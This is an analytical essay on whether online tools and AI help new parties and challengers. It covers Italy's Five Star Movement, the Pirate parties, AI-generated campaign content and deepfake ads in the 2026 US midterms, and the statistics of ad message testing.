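By 2007, broadband was helping to create the conditions for a new party in Italy. Some voters had stopped supporting the existing parties, and activists had found each other online, but they did not yet have a new party to vote for. Anyone studying Italy that year would have concluded that broadband was turning people away from elections, and would have seen no gain for newcomers. The first few elections after a technology arrives may therefore be a poor guide to its eventual effect.

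Mobile internet had a more direct effect on established parties. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2022) studied the spread of 3G, which first made it practical for many people to use social media on their phones. Their European data cover 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies between 2007 and 2018 (FREE Policy Briefs, *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet*, 2021). As 3G spread, governing parties lost a substantial share of the vote. Anti-establishment populist parties gained, but 3G had no effect on the vote for other opposition parties.

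The researchers attribute this to disillusionment with governments. Revelations such as the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, did more to convince people that their government was corrupt where they had 3G. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G improved people's opinion of their government. General unhappiness does not seem to explain the losses, since FREE Policy Briefs reports that 3G did not make people less satisfied with their lives.

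These results suggest that a party's message mattered more than cheaper communication. If cheaper communication were enough to help newcomers, other opposition parties should have gained too, at least the small ones, but as a group they gained nothing. Message may also have mattered in the Twitter study, where new politicians who used more anti-establishment language tended to gain more donations, although Petrova and colleagues urge caution about that result.

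Populist parties are not necessarily new. France's National Front dates from 1972 and Austria's Freedom Party from 1956, and both had fought many elections before smartphones existed. Guriev and colleagues therefore show that mobile internet hurt governments and helped some of their fiercest critics, both new parties and old ones. Most European countries also use some form of proportional representation, so the same gains in votes might have won few seats in the United States.

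### Why the results differ

These studies measure different outcomes. Donations pay for a campaign, which may win votes and then a seat, but much of the effect can be lost at each step.

Petrova and colleagues found that Twitter helped new candidates raise money, but the effect on votes was probably small. At the rate Jacobson estimated for challengers in 1986, adjusted for inflation, an extra $7,750 in 2014 would have gained a candidate less than a tenth of a percentage point. Few House races are that close, so the extra money may have changed the result of almost no elections.

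The effect of lower turnout on parties' vote shares also depends on who stays home. If broadband keeps the same proportion of every party's supporters at home, turnout falls but vote shares stay the same. If it keeps a larger proportion of large parties' supporters at home, small parties can gain vote share without winning any new voters.

In Petrova and colleagues' sample, the number of politicians on Twitter rose from 741 in 2009 to 1,834 in 2014. The gain for new politicians was still there 20 weeks after they joined, but the data end in 2014, before Twitter was a standard part of every campaign. When donors can easily discover many new candidates, those candidates may compete for the same money. Twitter also lets well-known insurgents raise money across the country, but this may not help the typical insurgent.

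House election results do not suggest that social media made incumbents much easier to beat. Nearly all the members who sought re-election in 2024 won, after more than a decade in which almost any challenger could have used Twitter and Facebook. Social media may still have helped challengers, because stronger party loyalty protected many incumbents over the same period and could have hidden this. But a large equalising effect on who wins seats is hard to believe, at least in the United States. There is better evidence that social media made candidates more equal in their ability to run a visible campaign.

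### How AI differs from earlier technologies

Like social media, AI makes communication cheaper and is available to almost everyone. If that were all it did, we could reasonably expect it to have the same effects as social media. More candidates would run proper campaigns, rich candidates would adopt the same tools, and few additional seats would change hands.

Social media mostly made it cheaper to deliver a message. Campaigns still needed people to write posts, edit videos and answer replies. A large campaign could hire a team for this, but a challenger with no staff might not have time to use a free Twitter account well. AI can do much of this work, which cuts a fixed cost. It could help newcomers in a way that social media did not, if its work is good enough to replace the staff they cannot afford.

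Twitter gave candidates a new way to be discovered, which seems to be why new politicians raised more money. AI that writes better ads offers newcomers less in this respect, because it does not find anyone to see them. If AI also leads every other campaign to publish more, people's attention may become harder to win.

AI may also help newcomers sooner than Twitter did. The gain from joining Twitter grew as more voters used it, which took years. A campaign can use AI to write and edit even if none of its voters use AI, so newcomers can benefit straight away. But opponents can copy them just as quickly, as Jungherr expects. Italy's experience fits Schneier and Sanders's view that newcomers gain more from organising differently than from cheaper messages. The internet helped newcomers there more once scattered activist groups had joined together in a party.

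## The Five Star Movement and the Pirate parties

The protest groups that broadband helped to create in Italy came together in 2009 as the Five Star Movement. It won a quarter of the vote at its first general election and was in government five years later. The Pirate parties, which began in Sweden as a campaign against copyright law, used similar online tools in dozens of countries, but most never won a national seat. Both began by organising online with very little money, which makes them the nearest precedent for a new party that relies on AI.

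### From a comedian's blog to government

Beppe Grillo was already one of Italy's best-known comedians when he started a blog in 2005. Casaleggio Associati, a consultancy headed by the web strategist Gianroberto Casaleggio, ran it. Readers who wanted to do more than comment found each other through Meetup, a website for arranging local gatherings that Howard Dean's supporters had used in 2004. *To Be or Not to Be 'Rousseauian'* (Giacomini, 2022) describes how Grillo's blog supplied the ideas, the movement's own blog coordinated activists, and local groups campaigned through Meetup and their own websites. Together these served many of the functions of a party newspaper and local branches, at almost no cost.

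Grillo and Casaleggio founded the party in October 2009. In the 2013 general election, it won 25.6% of the vote for the lower house and reported spending only about €350,000 on its campaign, in which Grillo toured the country's squares. But Grillo had spent some thirty years on stage and television building the audience that filled those squares. Few new parties start with such an audience, and no software could have supplied it. The party also got a lot of free publicity. Before it existed, Grillo's supporters had used the internet to organise two mass protests, one against politicians and one against journalists. The political scientist Lorenzo Mosca, in a symposium that opens with Dommett's *Defining the digital party*, notes that traditional media coverage of these protests helped to legitimise the newcomers.

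In March 2018 the party won 32.7% of the vote, more than any other, and formed a government with the right-wing League. By then Italy filled over a third of its parliamentary seats by plurality. This did not hurt the party, because its support was concentrated in the south, where it won most of the single-seat districts. Its share of the vote fell to 15.4% at the next general election, in 2022.

### Choosing candidates and policies online

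In December 2012 the Five Star Movement let its members choose its parliamentary candidates in an online vote. About 32,000 members took part, and each could vote for up to three of 1,400 hopefuls (Gerbaudo, 2019, *Are digital parties more democratic than traditional parties?*). Some candidates were selected with fewer than 100 votes. Luigi Di Maio, who became deputy prime minister within six years, received only 189, according to Giacomini.

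This made it unusually easy for people without money or connections to enter parliament. Italians in 2013 voted for a party's list and could not pick individuals from it, so Grillo's popularity and the party's name could elect candidates who had not built a public profile of their own.

In 2016 the party launched Rousseau, a platform named after the philosopher who argued that citizens who elect representatives are free only on election day. Members used it to pick candidates, vote on party decisions and comment on bills. They could also propose laws, and the party's members of parliament (MPs) would introduce those that won a vote. When an MP posted a draft bill, members had 60 days to suggest changes, but the MP did not have to accept any. Gerbaudo reports that most drafts attracted a few hundred comments, though a proposal for a guaranteed minimum income drew 4,190. After the 2018 election,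 it emerged that the party had heavily edited the programme its members had approved online, softening the most radical positions.

The leadership decided when to hold votes and what to ask. Members went against Grillo and Casaleggio in two of the more than 40 online referendums that Gerbaudo covers. One was on whether to repeal the crime of illegal immigration, and the other, almost a tie, was on whether to meet the incoming prime minister, Matteo Renzi. Grillo refused to accept the result when someone he disliked won the party's 2017 vote to choose its candidate for mayor of Genoa. By 2019 the party had expelled 60 of its representatives, often after an online vote to confirm the decision.

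Gerbaudo calls this "reactive democracy", because members mostly reacted to proposals from above, much as people click "like" on a post. Rousseau also had few registered members, about 100,000 in 2019, or roughly one for every hundred people who had voted for the party the year before. According to Giacomini, Italy's privacy authority fined the platform that year for security flaws and found that it did not guarantee anonymity and was open to manipulation.

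### The break with the founders

Gianroberto Casaleggio died in 2016. His son Davide took over the consultancy and also ran the private association that owned Rousseau, which gave him great influence in the party even though he held no office in it. The party's MPs were supposed to pay the association €300 a month each. In 2021 the two sides fell out over unpaid contributions and over who was in charge. The association had the membership list, so for a while the party, which had supplied the prime minister until that February, could not contact its own members without the association's help. The association handed over the list only after the privacy authority ordered it to.

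That August the party adopted a new constitution with a president, a national council and other bodies much like those of its rivals. It also moved its ballots to Skyvote, a commercial service that Giacomini says only handles voting. Members used Skyvote to elect the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte as president. He ran unopposed and received 93% of the vote.

Grillo kept the post of guarantor, which let him interpret the party's rules. He and Conte clashed over the party's direction and its limit of two terms in office, which Grillo defended. In November 2024 members voted to abolish the post of guarantor. Grillo demanded a second vote, and in December members confirmed the decision by a larger margin.

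The party has survived without him. It joined the centre-left coalition in 2026, and an Ipsos Doxa poll in late November put it on 15.9%, against 19.5% for the Democratic Party and 26% for the governing Brothers of Italy (Vinciguerra, *Sondaggio Pagnoncelli*, 2026). Polling averages also showed the party rising that autumn. But Sky TG24's *Supermedia Youtrend, rimbalzo M5S (e di Vannacci)* (2026) traced November's rise to a single pollster, and Castro (2026), in *Sondaggi, cosa c'è dietro il boom 5Stelle*, raised a similar doubt about a further gain in December. The party probably has about the same support as in 2022, which is half its peak.

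### The Pirates in Sweden and Germany

Rick Falkvinge founded the first Pirate party in Sweden in 2006. In April 2009 a Stockholm court convicted four men for their part in running The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing website, which made the party's main issue headline news. Seven weeks later the party won 7.1% of the Swedish vote in the European Parliament election. This gave it one seat, and it gained a second when a new treaty gave Sweden more seats. In 2014 it won 2.2% and lost both. It has never reached 1% in a Swedish general election.

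The German party got further. In September 2011 it won 8.9% in Berlin's state election, and all 15 of its candidates won seats. In 2012 it won between 7.4% and 8.2% of the vote in three more states, including North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous, according to The Left Berlin's *Whatever happened to the Pirates?* By mid-2012 national polls had it at 10–13%, according to *Pirate Pains* (2013) on the blog governancexborders. But in the federal election of September 2013 it won 2.2%, below the 5% it needed for seats and barely more than in 2009. It now has about 4,000 members, down from almost 31,000 in 2013, and no seats in any state parliament.

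Much of the excitement about the German Pirates concerned LiquidFeedback, software for making decisions online. According to The New Republic's *The Rise and Fall of the Pirate Party*, a 2011 op-ed in the New York Times said it could "completely upend German politics". Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, explain how it worked. Any member could write a proposal, such as subsidies for wind turbines, and others could add rival proposals on the same issue, such as subsidies for solar power. Proposals with enough supporters then went to a vote.

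Members could vote themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trusted, on one issue, a whole policy area or everything. The person who received a vote could pass it on. If Anna delegated to Ben and Ben delegated to Clara, Clara voted with a weight of three. Anna could take her vote back at any time and could check how Clara had used it, because all votes were public. In theory this solves a problem for a party with no staff, since people who lack the time to study a question can still have a say through someone who has.

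Many members feared that a few "super-voters" would collect enough delegations to run the party. Kling and colleagues tested this with the party's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which contain almost half a million votes on 6,517 proposals. Delegations were very unequal and became more so over time. But 85% of results would have been the same if nobody had delegated. Powerful users could often have decided a vote alone, but they overturned the result in only about a third of those cases.

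The records suggest a more ordinary problem of low participation by most members. Of 13,836 registered users, 1,156 voted more than 100 times and 54 more than 1,000 times. Use of the system rose after the success in Berlin, then fell sharply as members argued about whether super-voters were democratic. The party used LiquidFeedback to find out what members thought, but its conventions still made the binding decisions, so members could put a lot of work into a proposal without settling anything.

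### Iceland, Luxembourg and the Czech Republic

By 2015 Pirate parties were active in 42 countries, according to Kling and colleagues. Only three have won seats in a national parliament at a general election.

Iceland's Pirate Party won 5.1% of the vote and three seats in 2013, a year after it formed (Managing IP, *Pirate Party makes parliamentary breakthrough*). It led the polls for long periods before the 2016 election, which came early because the Panama Papers had brought down the prime minister, but won 14.5% and ten of the 63 seats. It wanted to advance its policies without taking ministries, and stayed out of government. It lost four of those seats in the next election, a year later (The Register, *Iceland's Pirate Party loses four MPs in new elections*, 2017).

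Iceland's Pirate Party kept six seats in 2021 but lost them all in November 2024, when its vote share fell from 8.6% to 3.0%. Inflation was high, and *The 2024 Alþingi election* (Einarsson, Harðarson and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of voters named the economy as the country's most important task, up from 13% in 2021. Almost half of voters switched parties. The Pirates, the Socialists and the Left-Greens won 9.3% of the vote between them, but each fell short of the 5% threshold. Hardarson (2024) notes that the three parties' voters had held similar views in 2021, so a joint list might have kept some of the parties in parliament.

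Two students founded Luxembourg's Pirate Party in 2009, and it entered parliament in 2018 with 6.6% of the vote. In *From Breakthrough to Breakdown?*, Kies and Dumont (2026) conclude that the internet made organising easier but "could not replace traditional structures". In 2023 the party had only about 650 members. It relied on two well-known politicians with large online followings, and it spent more on social media advertising than any other party in Luxembourg, though only about €60,000 over three years. In 2024 a conflict between the two leaders and a scandal over the party's finances became public, and its support collapsed.

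The Czech party is the main survivor. It won 10.8% and 22 of 200 seats in 2017, then ran in 2021 on a joint list with a party of mayors. Czech voters can favour individual candidates on a list, and they favoured the mayors so heavily that only four of the 37 people elected were Pirates. The party joined the government anyway. In 2024 the prime minister dismissed its leader, Ivan Bartoš, as minister for digitalisation after a botched attempt to put building permits online, and the Pirates left the coalition. In the October 2025 election they won 9.0% and 18 seats, on a list that included some Greens.

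| Party | First general election | Best result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Star Movement | 25.6% (2013) | 32.7% (2018) | 15.4% (2022) |
| Czech Pirates | 0.8% (2010) | 10.8% (2017, alone) | 9.0% (2025) |
| Icelandic Pirates | 5.1% (2013) | 14.5% (2016) | 3.0% (2024) |
| Luxembourg Pirates | 3% (2013) | 6.7% (2023) | 6.7% (2023) |
| German Pirates | 2.0% (2009) | 2.2% (2013) | under 0.1% (2025) |
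| Swedish Pirates | 0.6% (2006) | 0.7% (2010) | 0.1% (2022) |

### Gerbaudo's digital party

Gerbaudo argues that the Five Star Movement, the Pirates and Spain's Podemos belong to a new type, the digital party, which works like an internet company. It grows fast, has few staff or offices, lets people join for free and replaces local branches with a platform. In his view, this leaves a charismatic "hyperleader" at the top and a "superbase" of online supporters at the bottom, with little in between to check the leader. Digital parties therefore tend to concentrate power, despite promising to spread it.

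This description fits the Five Star Movement very well but the Pirates less so. The German Pirates had no dominant leader, and their members were so suspicious of concentrated power that they argued over who was collecting delegated votes. Dommett doubts that the type is stable or distinct. Established parties such as Labour and the Scottish National Party have adopted some of the same methods, and a digital party that acquires offices and committees may stop being one, as has roughly happened to the Five Star Movement since she wrote.

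Jasmin Fitzpatrick, another contributor to the symposium, questions the membership figures. If joining is free and nobody removes inactive members, the total can keep growing while the number of active members shrinks. Rousseau's history supports her. After hackers stole members' data in 2017, the party had to ask members to agree to a new privacy policy, and its membership fell from about 150,000 to 100,000.

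Mosca points out that few digital parties have become important, and warns against assuming that other parties will follow them. He prefers to call the Five Star Movement and Podemos "movement parties", which combine protest with work in parliament. Such parties existed long before the internet, and most either became more conventional or faded. Gerbaudo replies that a general theory of quite different parties does create problems of definition, but he thinks it is worth having because it can identify trends they share. In his book, he had warned that such a lean organisation might prove ineffective once the initial enthusiasm passed.

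### Why some of them broke through

Low costs cannot explain much of the difference in these parties' results. Pirate parties in 42 countries shared a name and a set of ideas, and all could use free software and social media, yet their vote shares ranged from almost nothing to 14.5%. Cheap tools probably explain why there were so many Pirate parties. Deseriis and Vittori (2019) mention in *The Impact of Online Participation* that participation platforms can lower the costs of campaigning and of coordinating independent teams of activists. This helps people start a party, but it also helps rival new parties.

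Public anger better explains the rise of these parties. The Five Star Movement grew during a long recession, and Iceland's Pirates after a banking collapse and the Panama Papers. Kies and Dumont summarise a comparison of 11 Pirate parties by the political scientist Simon Otjes, which found that age best predicted who voted for them, followed by distrust of politics and then support for internet freedom. In Luxembourg, too, the Pirates appealed mainly to people who felt alienated from politics. Those who liked the party for its policies wanted more public participation and cared less about digital rights.

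Voters who are angry about an issue do not necessarily trust a small party to deal with it, though. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and Germans were furious. The issue seemed perfect for the German Pirates, but they won 2.2% of the vote in the federal election three months later (The Christian Science Monitor's *Why didn't Germany's Pirate Party capitalize on NSA anger?*).

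The Five Star Movement probably grew so much bigger than the Pirate parties because it had a famous founder. No Pirate party had anyone like Grillo, and none won half the vote share that the Five Star Movement won in 2018. But Pirates entered three parliaments without a celebrity, so a new party doesn't need one to win a few seats.

Proportional representation made those few seats possible. The voting system also made a large difference in Britain. Nigel Farage's Brexit Party, which Mosca says was openly inspired by the Five Star Movement, came first in the May 2019 European election with 30.5% of the vote under proportional rules. In the general election that December, held under plurality rules, it won 2% and no seats.

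The voting system was only part of the reason. The Conservatives had also promised to deliver Brexit, and Farage had withdrawn his candidates from Conservative-held seats. This is the clearest case here of a rival taking over a new party's issue. The evidence that this happened to the Pirates is weaker, because they had already lost most of their support by the time established German parties talked about privacy after the Snowden leaks.

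### Why few of them lasted

Internal conflict is the usual explanation for the German collapse. governancexborders suggests that early success attracted people with incompatible ideas, who then fought in public over the party's positions. In early 2013 the political scientist Carsten Koschmieder told DW that the Pirates could build a lasting base of voters if they stopped "fighting internal battles" and developed serious policies. Online democracy isn't necessarily to blame for the fighting, since Luxembourg's Pirates fell apart over their leaders and money without ever adopting anything like LiquidFeedback.

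The Five Star Movement had plenty of conflict too, and expelled dozens of its own politicians while its vote was rising. Grillo's power to throw people out and end arguments, which nobody in the German Pirates had, made the party less democratic but may have helped to hold it together. This is an inference from two cases, and the same power caused problems later, when the party had to free itself first from Casaleggio's platform and then from Grillo.

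Governing was harder for the Five Star Movement, which lost almost half its vote share between March 2018 and the European election of May 2019, a year after joining a coalition with the League. Mosca argues that the alliance weakened most of the party's progressive policies and cut it off from the movements it came from. But the party did get its minimum income scheme through parliament. In 2022, when opponents wanted to scrap the scheme, the party campaigned to defend it and did best in the poorer south, where most recipients lived. By then it had voters who stood to lose a benefit, which is unusual for a party that relies on protest.

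Parties had managed all this before the internet. The German Greens won 1.5% in their first federal election in 1980 and 5.6% in 1983, under the same 5% threshold that stopped the Pirates thirty years later. They too distrusted leaders, and at first made their MPs hand over their seats halfway through a term. According to Mosca, they gradually moderated their demands, broadened their programme and built a conventional organisation. They lost nearly all their federal seats in 1990, recovered, and entered the federal government in 1998. From the beginning they had the support of a large environmental movement with local groups that already knew how to work together, which the Pirates mostly lacked. Kies and Dumont cite research that makes the same point about the Czech and Luxembourg Pirates, which did not grow out of an existing movement and so found it harder to build something durable. The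 Czech party still managed to do so.

An even closer comparison is Iceland's Women's Alliance, a feminist party that won 5.5% and three seats at its first election in 1983, almost exactly what the Pirates won in 2013. It peaked at 10.1% four years later. Hardarson writes that of the many new Icelandic parties since the 1970s, only these two survived four terms. The Women's Alliance, which had no website, stayed in parliament for 16 years, until 1999. The Pirates, who built their party around the internet, lasted 11 years, partly because elections came more often in their time.

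Online tools therefore seem to have helped people start parties much more than they helped those parties succeed afterwards. With these tools, the Five Star Movement built a national organisation within a few years, and two students in Luxembourg founded a party that reached parliament nine years later. But the parties that lasted still had to do the slow work of recruiting credible candidates, settling disputes and giving voters a reason to return when they were no longer angry. AI may help with some of that work, such as turning thousands of members' comments into a draft policy, a task that fell to a few enthusiasts on Rousseau and LiquidFeedback. Someone would still need the authority to adopt the draft, and members would need to accept the decision even when it went against them.

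## Producing and testing campaign messages

AI has made it cheap to write campaign material, produce videos and research an opponent. Challengers seem to use AI slightly more than incumbents in the material they publish, as the equalisation hypothesis would predict. But AI does not make airtime for ads cheaper, and campaigns still need to test ads on thousands of real voters to find out which ones work. If simulated voters become accurate enough, they could replace real voters in these tests.

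### Who publishes AI-generated material

For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber looked for the campaign websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. They found about 30,000 pieces of text and 104,000 images.

Pangram, a commercial detector, labeled each passage of text as human, AI or mixed and scored how much AI contributed to it. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, classified each image as made by AI or not. The two tools flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images.

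The researchers then gave each campaign a score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of its material that came from AI. The average score rose from 0.057 in 2024 to 0.076 in 2025 in state house races, and from 0.055 to 0.089 in state senate races.

Incumbents scored 0.014 lower than challengers after the researchers controlled for party, funding, office and state law. That is 20% lower in relative terms, but it is only the difference between about 7% and 5.6% of a campaign's material. Candidates for open seats, where no incumbent was running, scored in between.

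Money made even less difference. A campaign with about $238,000 scored only 0.002 higher than one with about $20,000. This does not fit well with the idea that poor campaigns use AI to replace staff they cannot afford, because they should then have used it more than richer ones. Extra money also had about the same effect for challengers as for incumbents, so the researchers think something other than funding explains most of the gap between them.

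Incumbents may have less to write, though the paper did not test this explanation. A state legislator who first ran in 2018 may still have the biography and policy pages from that campaign, while a new candidate has to write them from scratch. AI would then be reducing one-time work that the incumbent did years ago.

However, we can learn little about insurgents from these results. The researchers studied general elections and kept only the top two candidates in each race, so most people who lost a primary are missing. When they compared incumbents with challengers, they also dropped everyone who was not a Democrat or a Republican, so nearly every "challenger" is the nominee of the other major party.

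The image detector is also unreliable. The researchers tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, which had labelled half of them as AI-generated. It missed about a third of the AI images and flagged about a tenth of the others. The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound on AI use, but some of the campaign images the detector flagged are probably genuine. It flagged only 6.1% of campaign images, so its false-positive rate must have been lower there than in the test. Independent evaluations have found that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI, though it can miss text that AI only helped to edit.

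Much AI use also leaves nothing to detect. Of 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, about half had no detectable AI content. Most of the tools they bought were for outreach or logistics, and only four candidates had paid for one that can make images or other graphics. The researchers did not examine video. They also did not test whether campaigns with more AI content won more votes, and a challenger's AI-written policy pages may go unread.

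### What campaign professionals use it for

Surveys of consultants suggest that AI use is much more common than the detectors show. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites an American Association of Political Consultants survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. Nearly half used it several times a day. A newcomer who starts using AI is therefore mostly catching up with the professionals who work for established candidates.

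anchorchange's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* draws on a survey of only 68 campaign professionals, so its figures for each party are rough. Among Republicans, 71% used AI to draft emails, fundraising copy and speeches, and 61% used it to make images, video or audio, compared with 50% and 25% of Democrats. But 68% of Democrats used AI for research, including research on opponents, compared with 58% of Republicans.

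AI may help a poorly funded campaign most with opposition research, because the candidate can use the findings without buying airtime. A national party often gives its nominee a file on the opponent, but an insurgent has to compile one alone. Nobody seems to have measured how well AI does this research, and making a false accusation could badly damage a candidate without an established reputation.

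In the same survey, 29% of respondents used AI tools that their own teams or suppliers had built. Nearly all of these respondents were executives or directors. If large campaigns build their own systems while small ones use public chatbots, access to AI will be less equal than it looks. Schneier reports in *AI and the Future of American Politics* that Push Digital Group, the Republican firm that now accepts smaller clients, uses AI to create hundreds of versions of an ad automatically. It also uses AI for strategy, targeting and data analysis. A small campaign can make hundreds of versions too, but it may not have anyone to decide which to use.

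Republicans scored only 0.003 higher than Democrats in the websites, posts and emails that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied. The gap between the parties is far larger in the AI-generated ads of 2026, which are easier to notice.

### AI-generated advertising

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published the first count of AI-generated ads in the 2026 elections in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It published a second count in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and a third in October.

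| Date of count | AI-generated ads | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Ads that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

Walker and the New York Times reported the October total, but Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives a final figure of $187 million, with 90% of the ads coming from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The Wesleyan researchers found less than $50,000 in spending on such ads in the 2024 elections. They identify AI ads through disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so they miss ads for which AI only wrote the script. Some of the growth may come from a more thorough search.

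AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising, estimated these sums, which cover running the ads on television, streaming services and websites. The 220 ads counted by October cost an average of about $620,000 each to run. Phil Vangelakos puts the cost of a traditional production at $20,000 to $30,000, so making such an ad without AI would have added only about 4% to that cost.

The saving matters much more to a state legislative candidate with $25,000, but that candidate still has no more than $25,000 to spend on showing the ad. Ad spending in US Senate races alone approached $500 million from September 8 to 27, including more than $112 million in the Texas race, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

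AI lets rich campaigns work faster and show scenes that they could not have filmed. PolitiFact quotes the view that such fabrications would once have required "a full movie studio" and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), reported that Republicans used AI to show opponents alongside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. In Texas, the national Republican committee for Senate races used an AI version of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, to read out his old social media posts.

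Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reports that challengers and incumbents both made deepfake ads. In the Republican primary for a Kentucky House seat, one ad used fake footage to show the incumbent, Thomas Massie, holding hands with two left-wing Democrats. An ad supporting Massie showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Donald Trump in a foxhole. Gallrein won, but Trump had endorsed him, and a challenger in a race that cost $33 million in total can afford ordinary ad production.

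Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared in the most deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. His win suggests that a large lead in AI advertising was not enough to overcome a bad year for Republicans. The ads may still have had an effect, since Republicans lost ground across the country and Talarico might have won by more without them. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

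*Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that AI companies gathered data during the campaign that will help them show future ads to very specific audiences. Newcomers could benefit from ads that others paid for if the companies sell this targeting to anyone who asks, but they will be at a further disadvantage if the companies keep it for regular clients.

A candidate can also get AI content without paying for it or for airtime. Spencer Pratt, a reality-television star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, and fans made many of the AI videos that promoted him. Pratt shared many of them on his own social media pages, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) compares the cartoonish ads for Pratt to memes. Fan-made videos could help insurgents with enthusiastic supporters, since people who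 cannot edit video can now make one in an evening. But Pratt, like Beppe Grillo, was famous before he entered politics, and a candidate without fans would not get this help.

Novelty is another way to get free attention. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) describes three long-shot candidates in the 2024 presidential election who offered voters chatbots that imitated them. All three got widespread media coverage, but none came close to winning. OpenAI suspended two of the chatbots, Dean Phillips's and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s, and Kennedy's returned only after his campaign switched to another company's model. A campaign that replaces staff with AI is therefore subject to the AI company's rules.

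### How voters react to AI labels

Voters may punish a candidate they know has used AI. In an experiment by Matthew Dempsey (2026), cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues, people who saw a notice that AI had helped produce campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy.

This could hurt newcomers more than incumbents. Voters have usually already formed an opinion of the incumbent, while an ad may be the first thing they learn about a challenger. But an experiment of this kind compares labeled and unlabeled material, while a candidate with very little money may be choosing between an AI-generated ad and no ad at all. In that case, a small loss of trust may be worth accepting.

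Voters' objections also depend on how a campaign uses AI. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84% objected to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice. A candidate who cannot afford a recording studio might see that imitation as harmless, so even an honest attempt to save money can offend voters.

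Most campaigns avoid the penalty by not mentioning AI. About 30 states require some kind of disclaimer, mostly for deceptive content, yet only 27% of the ads in the October count had one. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no label on any of the 505 images on X that their detector had flagged as AI-generated, though some may have been genuine and many labelling laws would not have applied to the rest. A candidate who voluntarily discloses AI use may lose trust while rivals who keep quiet do not.

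The laws themselves add a small new burden. Wisconsin can fine a campaign up to $1,000 for each violation, and in Mississippi the maximum penalty includes five years in prison. An established campaign has a lawyer who can check which rules apply, but a first-time candidate may not know that the rules exist.

Labels may also do little to protect the target of a fake. Axios quotes a warning that people who see a fake video of a public figure doing something bad might still feel negatively about that person. Incumbents and challengers both face this risk, but an unknown candidate has fewer ways to reach the same voters with a reply.

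### Message tests

Companies that run message tests recruit people online and assign them at random to see one of several ads or something unrelated to the campaign. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other way, so a large enough difference in how they plan to vote must come from the ads.

Testing is difficult because the differences between ads are usually small. Suppose that about half of voters support a candidate and that one ad raises support by one percentage point more than another. If 1,000 people see each ad, chance alone will typically make support in the two groups differ by about 2.2 points, which is enough to hide the real difference.

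With n people in each group, this typical error is √(0.5/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the better ad at the usual level of statistical significance, the real difference must be about 2.8 times the error. For a one-point difference, the error can therefore be no more than 0.357 points:

n = 0.5 / 0.00357² ≈ 39,200 people per group

The campaign would need four times as many people to detect a difference of half a point as to detect a difference of one point. Researchers can reduce the number by asking about party loyalty first and adjusting for it when they compare the groups, but they still need thousands of people.

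Luke Hewitt, Nathaniel Lubin and colleagues based their finding that testing mostly benefits rich campaigns on an archive of 146 experiments, which tested 617 ads by 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. The archive includes every experiment these campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable, so the results include the failures. Several of the researchers worked for Swayable, which benefits if people believe testing is worthwhile, but the agreement allowed the academics to publish whatever they found.

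In down-ballot races in 2018, the average ad moved support by 2.3 points among people who had just watched it, and the ads' true effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects this standard deviation from 1.5.) In 2020, the average effect was 1.2 points in down-ballot races, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.8 points in the presidential race, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ads were therefore often 50% better or worse than average.

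Campaigns cannot easily predict which ads these will be. Hewitt and colleagues tested popular theories from academics and consultants, including that attack ads work better and that ads should contain facts, and found limited evidence at best for any of them. Features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in 2020. Another of the theories was that amateurish-looking ads persuade fewer people. If that is not reliably true, the network-quality commercials that Mark Meckler expects AI to provide may help a challenger less than he thinks.

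AI could help a campaign produce more ads to choose from, but how much this helps depends on how many people the campaign can test them on. The table shows a hypothetical campaign whose ads vary as much in effectiveness as those in the 2020 down-ballot races. The campaign tests several ads, divides its respondents equally among them and runs the one that scores best. The figures show how many points better than an average ad the winning ad is expected to be.

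| Ads tested | Gain with 5,000 respondents | Gain with 100,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The expected gain is b × τ² / √(τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects (0.5 points) and s is the error in measuring each ad (50/√n points if n people see it). The term b is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group usually exceeds the average, which is 1.16 for five ads and 2.51 for a hundred.

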